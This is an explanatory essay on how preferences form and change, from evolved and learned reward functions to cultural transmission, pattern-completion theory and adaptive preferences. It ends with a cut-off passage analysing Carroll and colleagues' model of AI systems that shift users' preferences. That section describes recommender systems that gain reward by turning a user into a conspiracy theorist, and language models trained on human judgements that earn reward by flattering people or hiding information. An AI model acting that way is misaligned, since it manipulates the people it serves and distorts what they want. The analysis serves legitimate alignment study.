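A meal satisfied the agent for only one step, so it was hungry nearly all the time and most of its rewards came from the top row. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower on each step when the agent is thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst, but the size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agent was rarely thirsty but didn't eat enough.

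The model therefore produced a dislike of thirst, even though its objective doesn't include water. The outer search found what was true in every environment (thirst gets in the way of eating), and each agent learned for itself where the water was.

The same method can produce something that looks like play. Psychologists have known since the mid-twentieth century that monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles for no reward. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated agents whose food appeared in closed boxes, but only in the second half of their lives. The best reward function gave hungry agents −0.01 a step when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, so they already knew how to get the food when it appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had to learn this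 after the food appeared.

### Learning rewards instead of listing them

Trying thousands of reward functions one by one is feasible only when each consists of a few numbers. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, used calculus instead. If $\eta$ stands for the numbers that define the learned reward, $\theta'$ for the agent's policy after an update, and $J$ for the designer's objective, the chain rule gives

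$$\nabla_\eta J=\nabla_{\theta'}J\ \nabla_\eta\theta'.$$

The first factor is how much a change in the agent's policy would have helped the designer, and the second is how a small change in the reward would have changed that policy. The agent maximised the sum of the game score and the learned reward, while the learned reward changed only in directions that raised the game score. This improved performance on most, but not all, of the 15 Atari games tested.

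Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained reward functions over many agent lifetimes. In one task, object A was worth between −1 and 1, object B between −0.5 and 0, and object C between 0 and 0.5, with new values in each lifetime. The learned reward led a new agent to try A and C in its first few attempts, discouraged it from visiting B, and then favoured whichever of A and C had turned out better. In another task, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, and the learned reward began to penalise the agent's preferred choice shortly before each swap.

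These agents seem to have changing tastes, but their reward function stays the same throughout a lifetime. The function takes the agent's whole history as an input, so this is state augmentation again, with a computer program selecting the function.

The experiments also give a reason to distinguish preferences from habits of behaviour. When Zheng and colleagues reversed the agents' controls, so that "left" meant right and "up" meant down, new agents could still learn what to do from the learned rewards, but policies that had transferred well before the reversal did badly. With the original controls, the best policy-transfer method had worked better than the learned rewards, because a new agent that inherits only rewards must still learn how to act. Inheriting rewards is therefore useful mainly when the actions needed to obtain them are likely to change. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function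 Search* similarly recommends searching for rewards when an agent may face many different environments, when its environment changes, or when its life is short.

The reward in these models is endogenous, but the modeller still supplies the fitness function, the distribution of environments, the agent's learning algorithm and the set of rewards to search. Singh and colleagues let rewards depend only on hunger and thirst, so their search could not have produced a reward for being in the north-east corner. In *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the designer lists notable events, such as eating and drinking, and the outer process sets only each event's weight.

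In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), each simulated agent inherits a reward function from its parent and learns during its life. Whether it dies or has a child depends on its own age and energy, not on a ranking of the agents. Rewards that help a population grow should become more common. The modeller still decides how much energy a meal provides and a birth requires, and these physical rules take the place of a fitness function.

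### Preferences that pay

Economists have studied the same two levels in games, using the indirect evolutionary approach that Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In these models, people choose what they prefer, and their choices determine how many offspring or imitators they have. Preferences that lead to more offspring or imitators become more common. The approach is called "indirect" because selection acts on preferences only through the behaviour they cause.

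Suppose the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma are now numbers of offspring. Some people are selfish and care only about how many offspring they have themselves. The rest, a share $x$, are fair-minded, with the envy and guilt parameters of 0.6 used earlier. They want to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with them and defect on anyone who won't.

If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, two fair-minded people can cooperate and get 3 each. A fair-minded person who meets a selfish one knows the other will defect and does the same, so both get 1, as do two selfish people. If a share $x$ of the population is fair-minded, fair-minded people average $3x+(1-x)=1+2x$, more than the 1 that selfish people get. Fair-minded people therefore spread even from a tiny share, as long as they settle on cooperating with one another.

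If nobody can see anyone's preferences, a fair-minded person has to treat every partner alike. When 90% of the population is fair-minded, she still cooperates and gets an average payoff of 2.7, while a selfish person averages 4.6 by exploiting people like her. The fair-minded share therefore falls. At 80%, the threshold found earlier, the fair-minded start defecting as well. Everyone then gets 1, so selection stops. Nobody cooperates, even though 80% of the population would still rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one.

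Envy works in much the same way. A responder in the ultimatum game with an envy parameter of 4 refuses any offer below 44%. If proposers can see her envy, a selfish proposer will offer her 44%, while a responder known to be selfish gets almost nothing. If they can't, both responders get the same offers, and the envious one loses money each time she refuses.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved general results of this kind in 2007, allowing for every possible preference over outcomes. When preferences are visible, a population is stable only if its members do as well against one another as any shared strategy would allow. When preferences are hidden, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are fitness, so its members behave as selfish people would.

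Most people can judge one another's characters only roughly. Selfish people also have a reason to pass as fair-minded, since anyone who succeeded would get 5 from every fair-minded partner. The argument that fairness can evolve therefore requires a signal of character that is hard to fake, which the basic model assumes.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull found a different route to cooperation in 2013, one that works when preferences are hidden. They dropped the assumption that people meet at random. Let $\sigma$ be the probability that a person with a rare new preference meets someone who shares it, as might happen among relatives or neighbours. The preference that survives is

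$$u(x,y)=(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y)+\kappa\,\pi(x,x),\qquad \kappa=\sigma,$$

where $\pi(x,y)$ is the fitness from doing $x$ when the partner does $y$. The second term is what she would get if her partner did the same as she does. Alger and Weibull call such a person *Homo moralis*, because part of her asks what would happen if everyone acted like her.

With $\kappa=0.6$, defecting on a cooperator is worth $0.4\times 5+0.6\times 1=2.6$ to her, and cooperating is worth 3. She also cooperates with a defector (1.8 against 1), which a player in the earlier model would not do at any level of guilt. A rare defector in a population of cooperators also has a fitness of 2.6 when $\sigma=0.6$, because she meets another defector 60% of the time. Moral concern survives here because it makes people choose as if they had taken into account who meets whom. With random matching, $\sigma$ is 0 and the selfish preference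 survives instead.

Evolution can therefore support fairness, selfishness or a kind of morality, depending on what people can observe and whom they meet. In each of these models, the modeller chooses those conditions and the fitness payoffs. To claim that people evolved to be selfish, or fair, we need evidence about the conditions in which their preferences evolved. A biologist can at least look for this evidence by counting offspring or recording who interacts with whom.

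### What parents pass on

Genetic evolution is far too slow to explain how attitudes in eastern Germany changed within a few decades. Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier's model of cultural transmission describes change from one generation to the next. Suppose a share $q$ of the population has one trait, say a strong belief in state support, and everyone else has another. A parent with the first trait passes it on directly with probability $d_1$. If she doesn't, the child copies a randomly chosen member of the population. Parents with the second trait pass theirs on directly with probability $d_2$.

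If each parent has one child, the first trait's share in the next generation is

$$q'=q\big[d_1+(1-d_1)q\big]+(1-q)(1-d_2)q=q+q(1-q)(d_1-d_2).$$

Copying from the population at random favours neither trait on average, so each trait's share changes only if one group of parents is more successful than the other.

Parents choose how much effort to put into passing on their trait. Bisin and Verdier assume "imperfect empathy": parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own preferences. A parent whose trait is already common can make less effort, because her child is likely to pick it up from other people. Suppose effort $d$ lowers a parent's utility by $d^2/2$, and a child like herself gives her 1 more unit of utility than a child unlike herself. If a share $q$ of people have the first trait, parents with that trait choose $d_1=1-q$ and parents with the other trait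 choose $d_2=q$.

If the first group's share starts at 0.2, its effort is 0.8 and the second group's is 0.2, so the first group's share rises to $0.2+0.2\times 0.8\times 0.6=0.296$. It then rises to 0.381 and 0.437, and tends to one half. Bisin and Verdier used this mechanism to explain why religious and ethnic minorities often persist for generations instead of assimilating into the majority.

The result depends on minority parents trying harder. If effort rose with a group's share instead ($d_1=q$ and $d_2=1-q$), perhaps because large groups run their own schools, a share of 0.2 would fall to 0.104 and keep falling. A researcher could test which rule is closer to the truth by comparing parents' effort in places where their group is large and places where it is small.

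The long-run mix of preferences also depends on how strongly each group of parents wants children who share its preferences. Suppose parents in the first group value a child like themselves at 0.8 and parents in the second at 0.4. Their efforts are then $0.8(1-q)$ and $0.4q$, and the first trait's share settles at two thirds. The model makes the share of each preference endogenous, but the list of possible preferences and the parents' desire to pass on their own remain exogenous.

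### Choosing by completing a pattern

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) try to do without a given utility or reward function. They model a person as though she had a large language model in her brain. Such a model continues a text by predicting what is likely to come next, and they propose that people choose actions the same way, through what they call predictive pattern completion.

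In the shorter 2026 version, Leibo and colleagues describe a decision as a series of steps. The person observes something, $o_t$, and retrieves related memories from her store $M_t$. A pattern-completion network, $p$, can add further thoughts by answering questions about the situation. Everything so far forms a sequence $z_t$, and the action is a likely continuation of it:

$$a_t\sim p(\,\cdot\mid z_t).$$

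She then stores the whole episode as a new memory, which can affect later choices.

In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that apples are forbidden would have a stronger effect and influence her in many more situations. If there is a plate on the table instead of a banana, Alice needs no memory that she shouldn't eat it, because the network learned that from its training text.

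The consumer in an economics textbook lists her options, works out the consequences of each and picks the one with the highest expected value. Leibo and colleagues think people more often ask what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. On this view, calculating expected value is itself a custom that people learn and that communities such as economics departments enforce. An economist may have a paper rejected, for example, if it breaks the rules of expected utility.

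Here a sanction, meaning an expression of approval or disapproval, is information that changes which action seems likely to follow, whereas a punishment in a game lowers someone's payoff. If Ana tells a friend that the prime minister has behaved disgracefully, the prime minister loses nothing, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave and may vote differently. People also learn what counts as disapproval from other people's reactions. With enough repetition, a rule that someone once had to recall becomes part of the network, and she follows it without thinking.

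This process produces preferences rather than taking them as given. For example, someone may conclude from her memories and the groups she belongs to that she is a person who likes rock music. That conclusion then becomes a memory itself and makes her more likely to choose rock. Leibo and colleagues cite as support a 1983 experiment in which people rated their lives as less satisfying after writing vivid descriptions of bad memories. The participants seem to have judged their satisfaction from whatever was on their minds at the time. This is good evidence about how people answer questions about themselves, but weaker evidence that they make everyday choices the same way.

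### Where does the first preference come from?

In the example, Alice's memory already contains "Alice likes to eat apples" when the story starts. According to the theory, an earlier process of the same kind put it there, so a much simpler version of that process can help show how much this explanation covers.

Suppose Ana remembers one coffee and one tea, and chooses each drink with a probability equal to its share of her memories. At first, she is equally likely to choose either. If she picks coffee, she remembers two coffees and one tea, and picks coffee next time with probability 2/3. Each choice makes the same choice more likely later. One person who starts like this may end up drinking coffee 90% of the time, and another 20% of the time, so even this simple model can produce different lasting tastes in identical people through early luck alone.

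But the average taste stays about the same. If 1,000 people each start with one memory of coffee and one of tea, about half of all their drinks will be coffee, both on the first day and ten years later. If they each start with nine memories of coffee and one of tea, about 90% will be coffee throughout. The modeller therefore decides how popular coffee is by choosing the starting memories. In a full pattern-completion model, prices, advice and disapproval can move the average, but how far they move it depends on what the network learned beforehand.

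Leibo and colleagues start with adults who already know their culture, and accept that their approach explains less about where culture came from or how children acquire it. In their simulations, people from one culture normally share a fixed network and differ only in their memories. They also observe that a network trained only on text from 1950 would absorb very different norms about men and women from one trained on text from 2025. So a researcher who wants to explain attitudes in 1950 has to choose a network that already contains many of them.

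The network is also the result of an outer process with a fixed objective, because its developers adjusted its internal numbers to make its predictions of text more accurate. Pattern completion is therefore a two-level model too, with accurate prediction in place of fitness. Alice need not want to predict text, just as an animal whose preferences were shaped by reproduction need not want offspring. Many commercial language models have also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a simulation that uses one relies on a reward function. A researcher could avoid that by using a network trained only on prediction.

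### Can it explain everything that utility explains?

Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory can explain all the behaviour that theories of utility or reward explain. They accept that people respond to incentives. If an agent's context includes the goal of maximising quarterly profits, a network trained on business writing will continue that context with actions that tend to raise profits. They argue that the agent doesn't need a utility function to do this, because it is completing a familiar pattern.

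The claim of equal power is plausible, but it holds in both directions. Suppose a network chooses action $a$ in context $c$ with probability $p(a\mid c)$, and these probabilities are all above zero. Define a reward function by

$$r(a,c)=\log p(a\mid c).$$

The partly random chooser used in reward learning picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{r(a,c)}$, which is $p(a\mid c)$, so she behaves exactly like the network. For the coffee drinker in the simple model, the fixed reward from each drink is the logarithm of the number of times she remembers having it. This is a habit of the kind Becker and Murphy studied. No record of her choices, however long, could show whether she was completing a pattern or maximising this reward with random error.

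This also weakens one of Leibo and colleagues' criticisms of economists. They say that methods for inferring preferences from behaviour fail when someone switches from rock to electronic music, because the methods assume a fixed reward function. This is true if the reward depends only on the music, but a reward that also depends on what the person has heard before can stay the same while her choices change, as in Stigler and Becker's model of music lovers.

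Even after the translation, the two theories are unequal in at least one way, because an economist needs the network to write down $\log p(a\mid c)$. In this case the network explains the behavior, and the utility function only restates that explanation. The theories compete only where both can predict what people will do.

### Is it simpler?

Leibo and colleagues argue that if two theories explain the same facts, we should prefer the simpler one. In their view, rational-choice theory needs both a mechanism that maximises utility and a utility function for every situation, while their own theory needs only pattern completion.

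That count leaves out the contents of the network. Ana's original utility function for coffee had a single adjustable number, 0.3. A large language model has billions, and its developers set them by training it on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The modeller also has to supply the starting memories, the rule for retrieving them and the questions the agent asks herself. One mechanism with all these inputs isn't obviously simpler than two mechanisms with a few adjustable numbers in total.

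A reasonable defence of pattern completion is that it gives a researcher less freedom to fit her findings than a new utility function for each application would, if the network really is the same every time. A language model's developers did not set its parameters to explain any particular experiment, and a researcher can use the same network for coffee, voting and table manners, whereas an economist often picks new payoffs for each game. Judged by that freedom, pattern completion could turn out simpler over hundreds of applications, even though it is much more complicated in any one of them.

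The advantage disappears if the modeller can write the memories after seeing the behaviour. Leibo and colleagues say that Alice would probably try to eat the plate only if she remembered that this plate was edible. A modeller who saw her bite into it could add that memory and claim to have explained the behaviour. A utility function that includes a person's whole history has the same weakness, because it can also fit any behaviour. Fixed utility at least rules out some patterns of purchases, as the shopper with two crossing budgets showed, while a network can prefer tea in one context and coffee in another without breaking any rule.

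Some of the evidence offered for the theory is loose in the same way. Expert bow makers among the Hadza of Tanzania make effective bows but don't understand some of the trade-offs in the design, and often explain their choices by saying that this is the Hadza way. They may be asking what a master bow maker does, as the theory suggests, but the evidence fits equally well with their wanting a good bow and sensibly trusting a design that has fed their families for generations. The theory also sets out to explain five facts about norms, but one of them, that people back norms with sanctions, follows directly from its definition of a norm. Two of its predictions, that populations tend to keep their norms and that newcomers adopt them, are conjectures that ordinary game theory would also lead us to expect.

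### A contest between forecasts

To decide between the theories, researchers would have to compare forecasts each side made before seeing the results. They could interview a few hundred people about their lives and record some of their ordinary choices. One team would fit utility functions to this data. The other would give the data to a language model as memories, and would fix the network, the retrieval rule and the questions in advance. Both teams would then forecast what the same people will do in new situations.

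The situations would have to be new to the network as well. A language model was probably trained on many descriptions of the ultimatum game, so it could predict offers of 40% to 50% by reproducing published results. An invented game with unfamiliar goods would be a fairer test.

Varying incentives and social meaning separately would help. For some participants, the researchers might raise the price of being late while keeping everyone's comments the same. Other participants would face the original price but overhear a stranger criticising someone else for lateness. An ordinary utility function should predict the effect of the first change well, because a formula like $x=am/p$ gives a definite number for any price. Pattern completion should do better on the second, where nobody's material payoff has changed. The test should use the best available economic model, including habits and a concern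 for other people's opinions, since outperforming a model of a purely selfish consumer would prove little.

The forecasts should be probabilities. A standard way to score them is to take the average logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If one team gives 80% to the choice Ana then makes and the other gives 60%, they score −0.22 and −0.51, so the first does better. A team that can explain any outcome gains nothing from this flexibility, because it has only 100% to divide among the possible outcomes.

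Researchers could also give the network another participant's memories, or none. If its forecasts were just as good, they would depend only on the network's general knowledge of what people do, and the experiment would not support the claim that each person's preferences emerge from her own experience. If a participant's own memories clearly improved the forecasts, especially of how she reacts to disapproval, that would be strong evidence that preferences form through pattern completion. But if a utility function with five or ten parameters did equally well, the economists' model would be preferable for its simplicity.

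## Whose preferences count when a policy or an AI system changes them?

When a policy or an AI system changes what people prefer, their preferences alone don't determine whether the change was good. Someone has to choose whether to judge it by what people wanted before, what they want now, or what they would want under better conditions. That choice would remain even if a model could predict every change in preferences perfectly.

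### When each policy creates its own supporters

Suppose a town can afford either a tram line or a large car park, and most residents would come to prefer whichever one they had lived with for ten years. Each policy satisfies the preferences it produces, so an economist who judges by preference satisfaction can't rank the two.

Comparing how strongly each preference would be satisfied doesn't help, because a utility of 9 for the car park under one ranking can't be compared with an 8 for the tram under another. The town could go by what residents want today, but earlier decisions about roads and buses helped shape those wants too, and the people who will live with the result may no longer share them. New products raise the same difficulty. Binder and Witt's *As Innovations Drive Economic Growth, Do They also Raise Well-Being?* gives preference change as a major reason why innovation's effect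 on well-being is unclear.

People often think less of things they can't have. The social theorist Jon Elster called this "sour grapes", after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A woman whose country bars her from university may come to feel that she never wanted to study, and an economist who judges the ban by her present preferences will conclude that it does her no harm. Elster called such preferences adaptive, and he doubted that satisfying them was enough for justice. He distinguished them from the wants of someone who deliberately trains herself to be content with less. The two people may have identical rankings and differ only in how they came to have them.

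### Progress by small steps

Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, tried to keep welfare comparisons possible by restricting how preferences can change. He also calls these preferences adaptive, but defines the term more broadly. A person who prefers basket A to basket B when used to B must still prefer A once used to A. Getting used to something can make a person value it more relative to the alternatives, but never less. Fixed preferences are a special case, so he argues that his assumption is at least as realistic as the traditional one.

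He agrees that economists can't directly compare two states if living in either one leads a person to prefer it. Instead, he looks for an improvement path from one to the other. At each step on this path, the person judges her present situation, by her tastes at that moment, to be at least as good as the one she just left. The path must also end with a definite gain.

Ana's coffee habit fits the definition. Her earlier utility function ranks baskets of $c$ cups and $y$ units of other goods by $(c-g)\,y$, where $g$ is half of last week's coffee. The table shows this score for three baskets, but only scores in the same column can be compared.

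| Basket | Used to 4 cups | Used to 6 cups | Used to 8 cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cups, 6 other goods | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 cups, 3.1 other goods | 12.4 | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| 8 cups, 1.9 other goods | 11.4 | 9.5 | 7.6 |

If Ana is used to 4 cups, she will refuse to switch straight to the 8-cup basket (11.4 against 12). But she will accept the 6-cup basket, and a week later, when she is used to 6 cups, she will accept the 8-cup one (9.5 against 9.3). Once she is used to 8 cups, she won't want to go back.

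Von Weizsäcker's main theorem is that, under certain conditions, improvement paths put all baskets in a single order, which a "quasi-utility function" $V$ represents. For Ana, $V = c^2y$. When she is used to $c$ cups, $g = c/2$, so more coffee raises the logarithm of her score at the rate $1/(c-g) = 2/c$ and other goods raise it at the rate $1/y$. These are also the rates at which they raise $\log(c^2y)$. The three baskets have $V$ values of 96, 111.6 and 121.6. With 10 dollars to spend and both prices at 1 dollar, the basket with the highest $V$ has 6.67 cups, which is where her habit eventually settled in the earlier example.

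The theorem requires that improvement paths never return to their starting point. Someone who quickly tires of whatever she has could swap tea for coffee and then coffee for tea, improving her position each time and ending up where she began. Von Weizsäcker (2014) reports in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* that all improvement paths avoid such circles if and only if preferences are adaptive. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) concludes that welfare economics with endogenous preferences is possible only under the same condition. He considers the condition realistic. Evidence that East Germans favoured the kind of state provision they grew up with fits it, but people who tire of their jobs or music do not.

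Ana's case also shows a moral difficulty, because a coffee seller could lead her in two steps to a basket that she would have rejected if offered it directly. Von Weizsäcker's measure counts this as progress because it judges each step only by the preferences she has at the time. It therefore treats consent to each step as consent to the overall change. That seems reasonable for someone who gradually learns to enjoy opera, but much less so for someone who gradually becomes addicted.

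Other economists have proposed replacing preference satisfaction with a different standard. Richard Layard favours happiness, but people may care more about other things, and their reports of happiness may also adapt to their circumstances. Robert Sugden judges an economy by the opportunities it gives people, whatever they turn out to want. His approach avoids choosing between earlier and later preferences, but it doesn't help a town choose between a tram and a car park when it can offer only one.

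### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The same problem arises when an AI system is the source of the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduced the dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP) to describe it. A DR-MDP is a tuple

$$M=\langle \mathcal S,\Theta,\mathcal A,\mathcal T,R_\theta\rangle.$$

The states $\mathcal S$ and actions $\mathcal A$ are those of an ordinary MDP. The set $\Theta$ contains the mental states a person can be in, and each mental state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$. The transition function $\mathcal T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$ gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next mental state, so the system's actions can affect both.

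Carroll and colleagues define a mental state as anything that affects how a person evaluates what the system does, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. They define it this broadly because the methods developers use to estimate rewards don't separate these. A person in one mental state can also evaluate what happens while she is in another, just as a sober person can have views about what her friends should let her do when she is drunk.

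A policy is optimal with respect to a mental state $\theta$ if it maximises the expected sum of $R_\theta$ over all $H$ steps, including steps at which the person is in a different mental state. If one policy is optimal for every mental state the person could reach, the designer can safely choose it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the next step, he is a conspiracy theorist if the system shows them and his natural self if it does nothing.

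| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's reward | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's reward | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stops being one. It is therefore unclear whose preferences should count.

Suppose the designer scores each step by the mental state Bob is in at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Doing nothing for $H$ steps earns $10H$. Showing conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 at first and 100 at each later step, so the total is

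$$-100+100(H-1)=100H-200.$$

Influencing Bob earns 0 over two steps, while doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. A system that maximises real-time reward over three or more steps will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If his first reaction were −1,000 instead of −100, influencing him would still earn more, but only over 13 or more steps.

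Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and a change the person can't undo. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than without it, influence is always optimal over a long enough horizon. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to using real-time reward, because the reward is usually a click or another sign of the user's interest at that moment. The music service that taught a listener to like different songs did the same.

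A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. This reply requires comparing natural Bob's −100 with influenced Bob's 100 on one scale, which von Weizsäcker thought economists couldn't do. Natural Bob could try to protect himself by reporting a dislike that grows with the horizon, but influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers, and the contest would never end.

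### Does it help to stick with the original preferences?

A designer could instead measure Bob's reward function at the start and use it throughout. The system would then leave natural Bob alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist then, the best policy under that function is to keep him one. If he lost interest by chance, the system would draw him back in, against his new wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again every year might not fix it, because if the system had kept him a conspiracy theorist, he would give the same answers.

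An AI system that maximises a person's original preferences can still have an incentive to change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he hates it once he does. A system that maximises his original reward function will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then give his life a reward of −10 at each time step.

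Finally, Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana doesn't want to be nudged, while energised Diana wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The rewards (10, −100, −100 and 100) and the effects of each action are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would nevertheless want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. No rule that uses only the mathematical structure can produce both results. The designer could add information about which changes are legitimate, but she would first have to decide what makes a change legitimate.

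### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table gives the best policy under each for Bob, Derek and Diana, who start out natural, ambitious and tired, respectively. "Influence" means showing conspiracy theories to Bob, pushing Derek into poetry or nudging Diana. Where policies tie, the table shows the one Carroll and colleagues thought least desirable.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | Diana |
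|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influence | Leave alone | Influence |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step | Influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Influence | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each step without the system | Leave alone | Influence | Leave alone |
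| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the system doesn't change how she develops | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Leave alone | Influence | Leave alone |
| Privileged reward | A version of the person that the designer selects | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, compared with inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

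The columns for Bob and Diana are identical because the two cases use the same numbers. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD protect both Bob and Derek, but they also leave Diana on the couch. With privileged reward, a designer can get the results she wants by selecting natural Bob, unhappy Derek and energised Diana, but then she has made the moral decision herself for each person. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious.

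The final-reward objective gives the system the most freedom to influence people, because it counts only the preferences they end up with. Even with a single step, showing Bob conspiracy theories earns a reward of 100 under his resulting preferences, while doing nothing earns 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human comparisons resembles this objective, since people judge an answer after reading it. A model can then earn reward by flattering them or hiding information.

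ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, applies the Pareto criterion to the versions of one person. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if every version of the person considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. From these policies, the designer selects one that cannot be improved for one version without making things worse for another. This is close to Zizzo's idea of seeking policies that are better by both the old and the new preferences. Maths lessons could pass if the pupil approved of them both before and after learning to like the subject.

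Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always counts as unambiguously desirable, so ParetoUD would often recommend it. The objection is fair for Bob and Diana, whose two versions disagree completely, but ParetoUD rejects inaction whenever some other policy is better for one version and no worse for the rest. A deeper problem is that inaction gets special treatment even though influenced Bob gives it −100 a step. It may also be unclear what counts as inaction. For example, a social network has to show posts in some order, and even a chronological feed influences its users.

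These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues chose rewards that seemed plausible rather than measuring them in real people. They also acknowledge that they used their own judgement to decide which influence is undesirable.

### Why a bigger state doesn't settle the question

State augmentation turned Ana's changing taste for coffee into a fixed utility function, so it is natural to try it here. The designer could put Bob's mental state into the state of an ordinary MDP and use a single reward function,

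$$R\big((s,\theta),a,(s',\theta')\big).$$

She still has to choose the reward for each step. When the system first shows Bob conspiracy theories, he goes from his natural state to the influenced one. Natural Bob would score this step at −100 and influenced Bob at 100. The larger state contains both versions of Bob, but nothing in it determines whose score to use. If she scores each step according to Bob's mental state at the start of that step, she gets real-time reward again, and the best policy is to influence him.

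Carroll and colleagues prove that a designer who has chosen an objective for a DR-MDP can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP. In their construction, the state records the whole history and the system receives all its reward at the end, according to that objective. An ordinary MDP can therefore express any of the eight objectives, but it doesn't help the designer choose among them. Becker and Murphy could leave this choice aside when they used a stock of past smoking to predict purchases, but a designer has to make it because her system will act on the rewards she specifies.

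### Shorter horizons

The simplest remedy is to make the system plan only a short way ahead. With a horizon of one or two steps, it would leave natural Bob alone. According to Carroll and colleagues, a shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and leaves less time for influence to increase the system's reward. But it also makes the system ignore long-term losses. Suppose clickbait earns 3 today and ordinary news earns 2, but after clickbait the user trusts the site less and every later day earns only 1. A system with a one-day horizon will serve clickbait. Over ten days, starting with clickbait earns 12 and serving only news earns 20, so a system with a ten-day horizon will serve news, except perhaps on the last day, when losing trust no longer reduces its total.

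YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, so the trade-off matters in practice. A designer who prefers short horizons has to assume that harmful changes are slow and harmless ones are quick. A short horizon also doesn't help someone who is already in a bad state, since a myopic system would keep showing conspiracy theories to Bob after he has been influenced.

### Informed preferences

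Another approach is to use the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought more clearly. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something like this for humanity as a whole. This approach could protect Bob, whose new preferences probably rest on false beliefs. But the designer has to decide which beliefs are false and what counts as clear thinking, and she can't observe what people would prefer under those conditions.

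An experiment with seriously ill patients suggests that telling people how their choices were influenced does not always undo the influence. In 2013, Scott Halpern and colleagues gave patients forms for choosing their care at the end of life. When the form had comfort care already selected, 77% chose it, but when it had life-prolonging treatment selected, only 43% chose comfort care. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the forms at random and let everyone change their choice. Only two of the 132 patients did. Perhaps the rest had come to endorse their choice, or perhaps they had no firm preference and saw no reason to decide again.

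### Limits on influence

A designer could also require the system to leave people's preferences as they would have been without it, as constrained real-time reward does. This assumes that the natural course of events is legitimate. If Bob's friends are turning him into a conspiracy theorist, the system would have to let them. The requirement would also defeat the purpose of therapy and education, which often aim to change people's preferences.

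Researchers have tested part of this approach in simulation. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which a program learned simulated users' preferences and how those preferences changed. A designer needs this information to limit the changes. But the experimenters assumed a known rule connecting the users' choices to their rewards, and real people may not follow that rule. Better predictions also would not show designers which changes to allow.

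In a 2014 article on markets and democracy, von Weizsäcker suggested a looser limit. He would generally accept preferences that people form under many competing influences, and distrust those that result from a monopoly of influence. An assistant that chooses most of what someone reads might come close to such a monopoly. This test is easier to apply than one based on what a person would have wanted without any influence, but it could miss cases where several competing companies all push people in the same direction.

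### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern the whole path of a person's preferences, because they think AI systems will inevitably influence people. Their model separates the person's preferences $\theta_t$ from her beliefs $b_t$, whereas a DR-MDP combines the two. It also separates the system's action from how the interface presents that action, and designers and institutions control the presentation. The system tries to improve the person's true well-being over the whole path, though it can only estimate that well-being, and it must meet several constraints on how it changes her.

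One constraint concerns conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. If $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures that conflict at each moment, a path $\tau$ is acceptable only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t,s_t)\le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}},$$

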